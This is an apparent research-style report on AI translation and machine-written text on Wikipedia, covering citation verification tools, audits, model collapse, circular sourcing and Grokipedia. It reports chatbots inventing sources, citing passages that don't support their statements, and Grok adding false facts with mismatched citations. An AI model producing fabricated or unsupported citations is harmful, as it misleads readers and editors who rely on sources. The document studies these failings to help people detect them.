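Song and colleagues name three conditions that helped the community learn from WikiVault and change its rules. The first is legitimacy, because an editor built the tool for a job that Korean editors already considered important. The second is limitations on its use, because the hurdle in the settings kept the number of users small. The third is legibility, because the tags let everyone see what the tool was producing. They think it will take time to judge whether WikiVault has been good for Korean Wikipedia.

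The evidence for the conditions is also limited. The researchers interviewed ten people, all of whom had used WikiVault, so the sample leaves out editors who disliked it enough to avoid it. One had helped design the tool, and one later joined the research team but did not analyse their own interview. The interviews show that some editors accept English references without reading them, but not how many do. The study covered mostly experienced editors translating for a single edition, so the results may not apply to beginners or to tools that write articles from scratch.

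Another translation project, run by the nonprofit Open Knowledge Association, went worse. It paid people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reported in March 2026 that editors had found errors added by the translations and restricted a number of the translators. *AI Wikipedia translations added hallucinated sources* mentions fabricated, swapped and unrelated sources, and says editors can now block any of these translators who makes too many faulty contributions. Such blocks are a useful addition to a daily limit, which restricts careful and careless translators equally.

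### When nobody can read the translation

Unlike Korean Wikipedia, the Greenlandic edition had almost no editors who could read both languages. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades. Outsiders added articles with early translation programs and later with AI tools, and much of the text was nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied the language at university level, kept deleting it. The case for closing the edition was that it had no real community and might misrepresent the language.

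People can do similar damage without AI. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't really speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with altered spellings. This went on for years because so few Scots speakers read the articles. Translation software lets people do the same thing much faster, and in languages they couldn't imitate themselves.

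Bad articles harm a model's grasp of a language most when there is little other text in that language. Suppose someone publishes 1,000 nonsense articles in a language that has ten million good pages online. About one page in 10,000 would be bad, and a model trained on all of them would still learn the language well. If the language had only 1,000 good pages, half of the training pages would be nonsense.

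Larger models may be able to make up for some of the false facts, because they can learn facts such as Canada's population from English text, but they can't learn Greenlandic grammar that way. A model that has learned bad Greenlandic will write bad translations, which someone may then add to Wikipedia. Because few of a company's staff or customers speak Greenlandic, the mistakes could go unnoticed for a long time.

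In research by Heather Ford, which Bjork-James summarises, Wikipedians worried that editions with few editors could lose human control over their content.

### How an edition could decide

Before allowing a translation tool, an edition should check that it has several active editors who are fluent in its language and can read the language of the original. If it has none, it should forbid the tool, however well the model scores on translation tests, because nobody would notice its mistakes.

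If it has such editors, they should time themselves reviewing perhaps twenty trial translations, including checking the sources. Suppose a review takes 45 minutes on average, and eight people can each spare three hours a week. They can review 32 articles a week, so the edition should cap the tool's total output at about 30 a week. A daily limit per person isn't enough, because the total grows with every new user. At WikiVault's rate of almost 180 articles a week, reviewing would take about 135 hours a week.

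The tool should tag every edit automatically and put each new article in a queue, where someone other than the translator has to approve it. Editors can then see whose translations contain the most errors. If they discover that the model has been mistranslating a certain kind of date, they can find all the articles that might be affected.

Before the tool goes live, the editors should also agree on who can switch it off, and when. They might suspend it if the queue would take more than a month to review, or if more than one in twenty sampled articles contains a serious error. Setting the thresholds early matters more than their exact values, because a tool is harder to stop once people depend on it. The edition should also be able to manage without the tool if its developers leave. In June 2026, The Signpost (2026) reported the disbanding of Community Tech, a team that had developed software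 for volunteers.

An edition that can't meet these conditions is better off forbidding AI translation than tolerating it, because editors using chatbots would produce the same unreviewed articles without the tags. It could still let editors use a model to look for mistakes in existing articles, as Bayer did, if they check each suggestion before changing anything.

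## Checking that citations support the text

Editors reviewing a translation or a suspected chatbot-written article spend much of their time opening its sources. A citation can fail in four ways, and some take far longer to find than others.

| Failure | Example | How an editor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A chatbot has invented a book about a railway station | Search a library catalogue or database |
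| The source doesn't support the claim | A real county history never mentions the station's opening date | Get hold of the book and read it |
| The source is unreliable | The date comes from a travel blog | Look into who publishes the site |
| Nobody can reach the source | A newspaper has deleted the page | Click the link, then look for an archived copy |

Software can quickly catch many invented sources. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that looks up references in several scholarly databases and returns results within seconds. It takes much longer to find a claim that the cited source doesn't support. An editor can confirm that a 300-page book supports a date by finding one sentence, but may have to read the whole book to be sure that it doesn't.

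Chatbots also make unsupported claims harder to notice. A person who gave a station's exact opening date and a page number had usually consulted the book. A chatbot can write the same confident sentence and cite a real county history that never mentions the date. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. The paper also describes a study in which about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited, though current chatbots may do better.

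### What Wiki Education found in 178 articles

In the summer of 2025, about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing 178 articles by its course participants that Pangram, an AI-text detector, had flagged. They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the articles, or about 12, had any, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources for information that those sources didn't contain.

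The share of articles that failed is hard to interpret, because Wiki Education doesn't specify how many bad sentences made an article fail. If one was enough, careful writers' articles would often fail too. For example, if an article has 20 cited sentences, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, close to two-thirds. Wiki Education's finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is more informative, because ordinary carelessness wouldn't produce that.

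In the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education began running participants' edits, including edits to drafts, through Pangram almost as soon as they were made. It emailed people whose text the detector flagged and used a new training module to tell all participants never to paste in chatbot text. The detector raised 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, but only 314 concerned live articles. About 5% of participants had an alert on a live article, compared with the 25% that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

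The drop is encouraging, but the 25% is an extrapolation, and there was no control group. Some participants may also have learned to disguise chatbot text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up six months later, reports that just above 10% of students' text was flagged. That figure is a share of text, including drafts, while the 5% was a share of people with alerts on live articles, so the two don't show that the problem doubled. The organisation admits it has no good way to tell how much chatbot text Pangram misses.

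Wiki Education treats an alert as a reason to check the text, not as proof of who wrote it. Staff remove the text from the live article and ask the participant to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may go back. This divides the work sensibly, because someone who has read the source can find the passage quickly, and a reviewer then only has to compare two short texts.

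### How often people's citations fail

Wikipedia had unsupported citations long before chatbots. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split the cited sentences in 1,485 biographies into nearly 100,000 separate claims. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each claim with the cited web pages, and it classified 26.5% of the claims as unsupported.

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports a similar result from human experts on a different subject. The experts graded 375 statements about human genes without knowing which came from Wikipedia and which from an AI system called WikiCrow. They marked 24.9% of the Wikipedia statements as "cited and unsupported", but only 13.5% of WikiCrow's. According to The Signpost, the researchers had left out very short and incomplete Wikipedia articles, so these didn't skew the comparison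 in WikiCrow's favour. WikiCrow writes from scientific papers it retrieves, and its result suggests that a well-designed AI system can cite sources more accurately than people do, at least on this subject.

An unsupported claim can still be true, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of Wikipedia is false. Walden and colleagues could check only sources freely available online. If a sentence cites a website for one fact and a printed book for another, the second fact would look unsupported. Their method is also strict, because it counts every small part of a sentence as a separate claim.

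In *AI Source Verification*, the documentation for a checking tool, an editor who goes by Alaexis estimates that 2% to 5% of references have a genuine accuracy problem. This figure is much lower because it counts only problems worth fixing. The baseline could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 27%, depending on how strict the checker is. To compare chatbot text with human text, the same people would have to check both by the same rule, but Wiki Education reviewed only the articles that Pangram had flagged.

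The closest comparison for its participants is probably other newcomers. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, includes a Foundation researcher's review of 51 claims that people with fewer than ten edits added in December 2025. The cited source fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and didn't support another 25%. The rest cited pages that were in other languages or that the researcher couldn't open. Some of these newcomers may have used chatbots themselves, so this isn't a purely human baseline, but their citations still did far better than those in an article where nearly every sentence fails.

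### How software checks a citation

The Foundation researcher was preparing to test whether software could do this checking. One claim in the sample was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to join a major label when it signed with A&M Records in 1989. The software first extracts the claim, usually by taking the sentence before the footnote. It then downloads the cited page, strips out the menus and looks for the passages closest in meaning to the claim. Finally, a language model scores how well those passages support the claim.

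The last step is to pass doubtful cases to an editor, and there are many of them because most sentences make several claims. The researcher counted four claims in the Soundgarden sentence and an average of 4.5 in the first fifty sentences. If the source mentions the A&M contract but not the year, it supports only part of the sentence, and an editor has to decide whether that is enough.

Much of the difficulty is in getting the source's text. About 10% of new citations had nothing the software could check, mostly because they had no web link. Roughly a quarter of the websites blocked the software, and another 10% or so returned a paywall or a page without the full text. The researcher estimates that software can't evaluate almost half of new citations. The rest would still come to about 40,000 edits a month on the English Wikipedia, or nearly one a minute.

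*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, an early system for checking citations, built mainly at Meta. SIDE divides a cited source into passages, scores how well each one supports the claim, and keeps the highest score. Its developers trained it to do this on millions of existing Wikipedia citations, assuming that most of them were good. If the score is low, SIDE searches a copy of the web for a better source.

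To test SIDE, the researchers mixed citations that editors had marked as failing with citations from featured articles. When they set SIDE to flag only the worst cases, about 90% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 15% of the failing citations. The test was also easier than real editing, because many of the failing citations linked to a very general page, such as a newspaper's home page. Counting the parts of the web address alone worked surprisingly well. According to Scientific American, when Wikipedia users compared SIDE's suggested sources with the existing ones, 21% preferred SIDE's, 10% preferred the existing ones, and 39% had no preference.

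Editors can now use general-purpose models for the same job. Alaexis's tool lets them click a footnote and get a verdict with an explanation. It catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones, though these rates come from a test set of only about 100 checks.

Even with those rates, most of the tool's flags on ordinary articles will be wrong. Suppose 40 of 1,000 citations are bad. The tool would catch 28 of them and, at a 15% error rate, wrongly flag 144 of the 960 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Suppose instead that an editor uses it on text that looks machine-written, where 700 of 1,000 citations are bad. It would catch 490 and wrongly flag 45, so more than nine flags in ten would be correct. An AI detector can therefore help editors choose where to check citations even if it is too unreliable to justify punishing anyone.

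Some false alarms happen because the software misses the relevant passage. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025), the full account of Tilman Bayer's month of checking featured articles, includes an example from the page on the video game *Terraria*. ChatGPT flagged the citation for the game's sales of 64 million copies because the source was a news story about a different game, *The Witcher 3*. But the story mentioned *Terraria*'s sales in passing, so the citation was fine.

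All of these tools start from an existing citation. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes a system that finds sentences that need a citation but don't have one. Its developers tested it on the ten Wikipedia language editions with the most active users and found that small models may offer the best balance between accuracy and speed.

### Finding contradictions within Wikipedia

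Software can find some errors without opening any outside source, by looking for contradictions within Wikipedia. In Bayer's experiment, the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, listed 70 floors in its fact box but 67 in its introduction. The wrong number came from an apparent act of vandalism in 2020 and stayed up for about five years, even though the article had passed a review for accuracy.

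Contradictions between articles are harder to find, because an editor has to know which other pages to check. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built to help find them. CLAIRE takes a single fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that might contradict it, and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next. It then gives the editor a score and the conflicting passages.

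The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 facts from randomly chosen parts of the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. With 99% confidence, the rate for the whole encyclopedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%, or at least 37 million facts. The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE must have missed some.

The team assembled a larger collection of contradictions, more than half of which involved numbers. Many of the numbers, often years, differed by only one.

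Eight experienced editors also found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. But the researchers had picked articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary article could be smaller. CLAIRE isn't accurate enough to work alone. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent one, it would score the contradictory one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

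A contradiction shows that something needs checking, but an editor still has to open the sources to find out which article is right. If two articles copied the same wrong date, CLAIRE will find no contradiction.

These contradictions also affect the tests developers use to grade models. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a successor to the FEVER test.

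### How to audit an edition

All of these tools miss errors, so editors who want to know an edition's failure rate have to check a random sample of its claims by hand. If they check 200 claims against the cited sources and 24 fail, the estimated failure rate is 24/200, or 12%. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%.

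If they repeat the audit a year later and get 16%, the difference could easily be chance. The table shows how many claims they would need to check in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, using the conventional 5% significance threshold.

| Change in the true failure rate | Claims needed in each audit |
|---|---|
| From 12% to 24% | About 160 |
| From 12% to 18% | About 550 |
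| From 12% to 15% | About 2,030 |
| From 12% to 9% | About 1,640 |
| From 12% to 6% | About 350 |

Two audits of 200 claims each would reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 22% or 23%. At five minutes per claim, each audit would take about 17 hours. Detecting a rise to 18% would take about 92 hours across both audits, a lot of work for a small edition but manageable for a large one. Editors who are mainly worried about chatbots should audit recently added text separately, because even a big change there would hardly affect the average for the whole encyclopedia.

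Drawing 200 claims at random from a list of all cited claims gives a more precise estimate than checking ten claims in each of 20 articles, although the second method lets the checker stay with one subject for a while. Wiki Education found that bad citations tend to cluster in the same articles. If the correlation between claims in the same article is 0.2, 200 claims from 20 articles provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent claims. The interval would then widen to between 4.5% and 19.5%.

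Editors should report claims whose sources they can't open separately. Suppose they can't open the sources for 40 claims in a sample of 200, and 24 of the other 160 fail the check. The failure rate among the claims they could check is 15%, but the rate for the full sample could be anything from 12% to 32%.

They also need to agree in advance how to count partial support, and to have two people check some of the same claims. When Walden and colleagues did this with 160 claims, agreement was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If last year's checkers were more lenient than this year's, the failure rate will seem to have risen even if the citations are no worse.

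### Sources that disappear, or were never sound

A citation that passes an audit can fail later. The Foundation researcher's software tried 251 links a few weeks after editors had added them, and five led to missing pages. Many more sites blocked the software, but a person with an ordinary browser might still be able to open those. A publisher can also change a page's text, leaving a working link to a page that no longer supports the claim.

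The usual remedy is to link to a copy in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves web pages. According to another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, some websites, including Reddit, have begun to block the archive too. Editors could prepare for this by quoting the supporting sentence in the footnote when they add a source. A later reader couldn't be certain the quotation was accurate, but would at least know what to look for.

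A source may still be available after its publisher has retracted it, as scientific journals do when they discover serious errors or fraud in a paper. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) summarises a study by Haohan Shi and colleagues, who identified 1,181 citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia. They classed 71.6% as problematic, because editors had added them before the retraction, or had added them afterwards without mentioning it in the text. These citations stayed up for a median of 3.7 years, and corrections took longer when other scientists had cited the paper often.

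A tool that checks only for support would pass most citations of retracted papers, because the papers still contain the claims. RetractionBot, a program on Wikipedia, adds a prominent notice to the reference but doesn't rewrite the sentence that relies on the paper, so readers who skip the footnotes won't know about the retraction.

Machine-written sources cause a similar problem. Nature (2026) reported on invented references in published research papers. An editor who checks such a paper may find that it supports the Wikipedia article's claim, even though the source the paper cites for that claim doesn't exist. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, looks much like a reference work. PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia passages that differ from Wikipedia's and found that the new material lacked references, cited sources that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated.

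Editors usually deal with bad sources by judging the publisher. *Assessing Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2025) describes a model that rates websites by how long links to them stay in articles and what kinds of editors add or remove those links. The model works across languages because it relies on behaviour instead of wording. But a new website full of machine-written text has no track record, and a bad source may have lasted for years only because nobody opened it. To be sure of a claim, an editor sometimes has to find out where the source got it, because the source may have taken it from Wikipedia.

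## Limiting the return of model output into training data

Citing a source in Wikipedia does not confirm a fact if the source took that fact from Wikipedia. Chatbots make such loops easier to start. A model learns from an article, somebody pastes the model's answer into another article, and a later model learns from that one. This is recursive contamination, and it can do two different kinds of damage.

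Recirculating model output carries two risks. One is model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose accuracy and variety, starting with rare material. The other is the repetition of a particular false claim until it looks well supported. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly distinguishes the closed loop of training from an open social loop, which can run without anyone retraining a model.

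### How copies of copies lose information

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes early collapse, when a model loses the rarest cases, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data. The main cause is sampling. Any finite sample of text leaves some things out, and the next model trained on it can't learn them.

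The simplest case uses numbers instead of text. We draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and then fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The new curve's centre is the average of the numbers, and its variance, a measure of spread, is their average squared distance from that centre.

This variance tends to be slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. If the true variance is σ², the squared distance between the average of 100 draws and the true centre is σ²/100 on average, so the expected variance of the new curve is σ² − σ²/100, or 0.99σ². Fitting another curve to 100 draws from the new one shrinks the expected variance by another 1%. After 100 generations, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

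Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, even though its expected value stays the same. Suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% in each generation. The average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the original. Over many generations, the variance shrinks in nearly all runs but grows so large in a few that the average stays the same.

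Model collapse takes longer when each generation is trained on a larger sample. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that when a bell curve is repeatedly re-estimated from its own samples, its spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each. By the paper's formula, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 63% chance of surviving one round of copying and a 16% chance of surviving ten. A word that appears 100 times will almost certainly survive ten rounds. If facts behave like words, repeated copying threatens rarely mentioned facts, such as the opening date of a small railway station, but not widely repeated ones, such as Paris being the capital of France.

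Shumailov and colleagues also tested a very small language model, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on text from Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

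### Keeping the original data

The jackrabbit text came from an experiment in which each generation's output replaced all the earlier training data. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared this replacement with accumulation, in which each model learned from the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

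The error can be calculated exactly for linear regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several inputs. With d inputs, T data points per generation and random noise of variance σ², the first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error after n generations is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first model's, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

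| Generation | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The squares appear because the error is measured as squared distance. The data from generation i make up 1/i of the training set when they enter it, so their noise shifts the model by only 1/i as much as before. By generation 100, the real data are 1% of the training set, yet the error has almost stopped growing.

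Even a bounded error can grow, in this case by up to 64%. Accumulating data worked better in the experiments with language models, where the error stayed the same or fell. But those models had at most 125 million parameters, and the "real" data were simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. In a test with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. An encyclopedia's rare facts could be lost in the same way.

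### The dispute since 2024

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), also using regression, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that larger training sets can eventually stop helping if as little as 1% of the data is model-generated. Mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem unless the model-generated share shrinks towards zero.

The result from Dohmatob and colleagues is less alarming than it sounds, because in their formula for very large training sets the extra error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. A 1% share produces 0.01% of the extra error that purely synthetic data would, and a 30% share produces 9%. Their result is compatible with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, because the two teams assumed different kinds of mistake. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed fresh random noise in each generation, which partly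 averages out. Dohmatob and colleagues assumed synthetic data that differ from reality in a consistent way, which more data of the same kind can't correct.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with image models, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare material, but they don't know how much or how quickly.

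The effect of synthetic text also depends on how it was made. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training on large amounts of data reached the same error five to ten times faster than training on ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style documents written from scratch by a model did worse, in the way that collapse theory predicts. The study covered only one generation, so it can't show what happens when models repeatedly learn from one another's output.

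*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text. The company Pleias generated almost 80 billion tokens, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on English Wikipedia or on educational documents. It did worse than a leading model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge. This is good evidence that synthetic text need not ruin a model, but using it makes the original articles more important. Pleias expanded each passage about a hundredfold, so a wrong date in one passage would have been repeated many times in the training data.

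By November 2026, researchers had largely shifted from studying total collapse to studying the loss of rare material. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating data prevented complete collapse, and tries to forecast when a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays the argument that languages with little text online may suffer earlier and more severely. Most of the theory follows a single chain of models, each learning from the one before, but *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that thousands of models draw on and add to the same text, so one model's tendencies can spread to many others.

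### How a claim returns as its own source

In July 2008, an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers and an academic book later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 newspaper story as the source for the name.

Circular sourcing occurs when someone repeats a claim from Wikipedia elsewhere and an editor then cites that repetition as a source for the claim. A made-up nickname can become real if enough people use it, but repeating a false opening date doesn't make it true.

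Suppose a Wikipedia article gives a station's opening date as 1878 instead of 1887, without a source. The owner of a travel site asks a chatbot for a page about the railway line, and the chatbot repeats 1878. An editor then removes the date from Wikipedia because it has no source. Another editor finds the travel site and restores the date with a footnote. Neither editor has been unreasonable, but the error is now harder to remove because it has a citation.

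People made such loops long before chatbots, but copied text often kept the original wording, so an editor could recognise it. A chatbot rewrites the sentence and may not mention where the date came from. Each new copy makes a later model more likely to learn the date, and that process does not distinguish independent reports from paraphrases of a single mistake.

Keeping the original human text would not help here, because a person made the original mistake.

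### An illustration of the long-run error rate

A simple calculation shows how the loop might affect a whole reference work. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let m be the share of new text that models write. People write the rest, with an error rate of e₀ after the usual checking. The models learn from the existing work, so they repeat its errors, at a rate of E, and add new ones at a rate of h. Editors catch a share c of the errors in the machine-written text. The error rate of the next batch of text is then:

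m(1 − c)(E + h) + (1 − m)e₀

After enough rounds the rate stops changing. Setting the expression equal to E and solving gives the long-run error rate:

E = [m(1 − c)h + (1 − m)e₀] / [1 − m(1 − c)]

Suppose people make errors in 2% of their statements, while models repeat the errors in their training data and add errors to another 5% of statements. If models write 30% of new text and nobody catches their errors, the long-run error rate is 0.029/0.70, or about 4.1%. If editors catch half of the models' errors, it is 0.0215/0.85, or about 2.5%.

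| Share of new text from models | No errors caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 22% | 4.0% | 0.9% |

If editors catch more than h/(e₀ + h) of the errors in machine-written text, that text ends up more accurate than the human text, and the overall error rate falls below 2%. This threshold is about 71% with these numbers, regardless of what share of the text models write.

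At a share of 30%, the loop itself adds little to the error rate. If the models learned only from the old text, with its 2% error rate, and nobody caught their errors, the overall error rate would still be 3.5%. At a share of 80%, it would be 6% without the loop and 22% with it.

The table is probably too optimistic about checking, because it assumes that the share of errors editors catch (c) doesn't depend on the share of text models write (m). Suppose editors catch 90% of the errors when models write 5% of the text. If models write 80% and editors have no more time for checking, there is 16 times as much to check, so editors catch less than 6% of the errors and the long-run error rate is about 17%. The calculation also assumes that each round replaces all the old text and that models learn only from the reference work. Real works change more slowly, and models can learn the right answer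 elsewhere.

### Machine-altered text in tests and retrieval

In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated what could happen to the tests and search systems that rely on Wikipedia. They began with Flores, a translation test made of English Wikipedia sentences and human translations of them. They replaced the human translations in the answer key with GPT-4o-mini's translations of the English sentences into 11 languages.

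Most translation systems scored higher with the machine-written key, although the systems had not changed. In French, a system from Facebook had scored 87.0 and one from a Helsinki group 88.4. With the machine-written key, Facebook's system scored 96.8 and the Helsinki system 89.4, so their order reversed. The measure is based on overlap with the key's wording, so it favours a system that happens to write like GPT-4o-mini. Scores this high are unusual for machine translation, so the change of order is more informative than the exact numbers.

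The team also simulated retrieval and concluded that systems may give worse answers when they draw on Wikipedia text that a model has reworked instead of the original. Both simulations represent an extreme case. The researchers estimated that models had influenced only about 1% of the text in some categories of English Wikipedia by January 2025, based on the growing use of words common in chatbot output, such as "crucial" and "additionally".

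### Grokipedia

xAI's model Grok does most of the writing and checking on Grokipedia. Elon Musk's company launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it had more than 5.6 million by early 2026. Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Readers can't edit articles, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. From December 2025, Grok was also proposing most of the changes it reviewed.

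Musk presents Grokipedia as a truth-seeking alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers left-wing propaganda, and supporters hope it will correct a liberal slant in online reference works. Their case is also partly practical, because a model can produce millions of articles in months, however obscure the subjects. The journalist Bill Adair found Grokipedia's articles badly written and full of mistakes, but he also thought that it adds context Wikipedia often lacks and can give some articles more balance. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a critic of it, found correct facts about himself on Grokipedia that Wikipedia didn't have, along with invented ones.

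Much of Grokipedia's text draws on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly every Grokipedia article within days of the launch. (Triedman works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, though not on this study.) They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to Wikipedia's versions, where 1 means identical in meaning, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice also contained copied passages, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

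The two encyclopedias differ more in their sources.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with high scores from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

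Readers who distrust Wikipedia's editors will give little weight to the first three rows, but the outside ratings show the same pattern. Grokipedia's articles are also much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad source.

*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares the kinds of sources that Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite, and a later version repeats the analysis on 200 core topics collected in September 2026. Grokipedia cited a smaller share of academic and news sources than Wikipedia, and fewer sources per 1,000 words. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's, but Grokipedia's top 100 account for only a quarter of its citations, and the two studies looked at different articles.

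In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compressed 9,279 pairs of articles with the compression program gzip. Grokipedia's text was more compressible, meaning more repetitive and predictable. This is a mild form of the loss of variety that collapse researchers worry about, but it does not directly show whether the articles are true. None of these three studies counted factual errors, though PolitiFact found individual ones. In one article otherwise copied from Wikipedia, an added sentence said that the singer Feist's father had died in May 2021, and cited an article from 2017.

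Such additions can spread through other companies' products. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 often cited Grokipedia. The Verge also found Grokipedia citations in Google's AI products, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, mostly for niche or very specific factual questions. On such questions, a chatbot is least likely to find another page that contradicts a mistake. If it cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, they may not be independent sources, because the Grokipedia article may be derived from the Wikipedia one.

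Grokipedia's visibility in Google's results fell sharply in February 2026, which shows that a search company can limit the problem quickly. Wikipedia's editors have also deprecated Grokipedia as a source, partly because of circular sourcing. But around April 2026, Grok stopped reviewing suggestions and updating Grokipedia's articles, and it didn't resume until September. In the meantime, readers who noticed a mistake had no way to get it fixed, though chatbots could still retrieve the page.

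### Filters and labels

Developers can try to remove machine-written text before training. Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, describe a filter that looks across a whole collection for signs such as a narrow vocabulary and missing rare phrases. In their small experiment, the contaminated text hadn't made the trained model less accurate, so they couldn't show that removing it would help. They also warn against removing too much. If 5% of a collection is synthetic and a developer removes 10%, at least half of the removed text is human writing. Some of that is likely to be formulaic but useful, such as short articles about railway stations.

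Provenance labels avoid the guesswork by recording who or what produced a piece of text, when, and from which sources. WikiVault's tag on each translation is a simple example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also discusses watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the text. In one design, the model slightly favours words from a secret list. If the list covers half the vocabulary, a person would use about 100 listed words in a 200-word passage, while the model might use 140. A person would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million passages.

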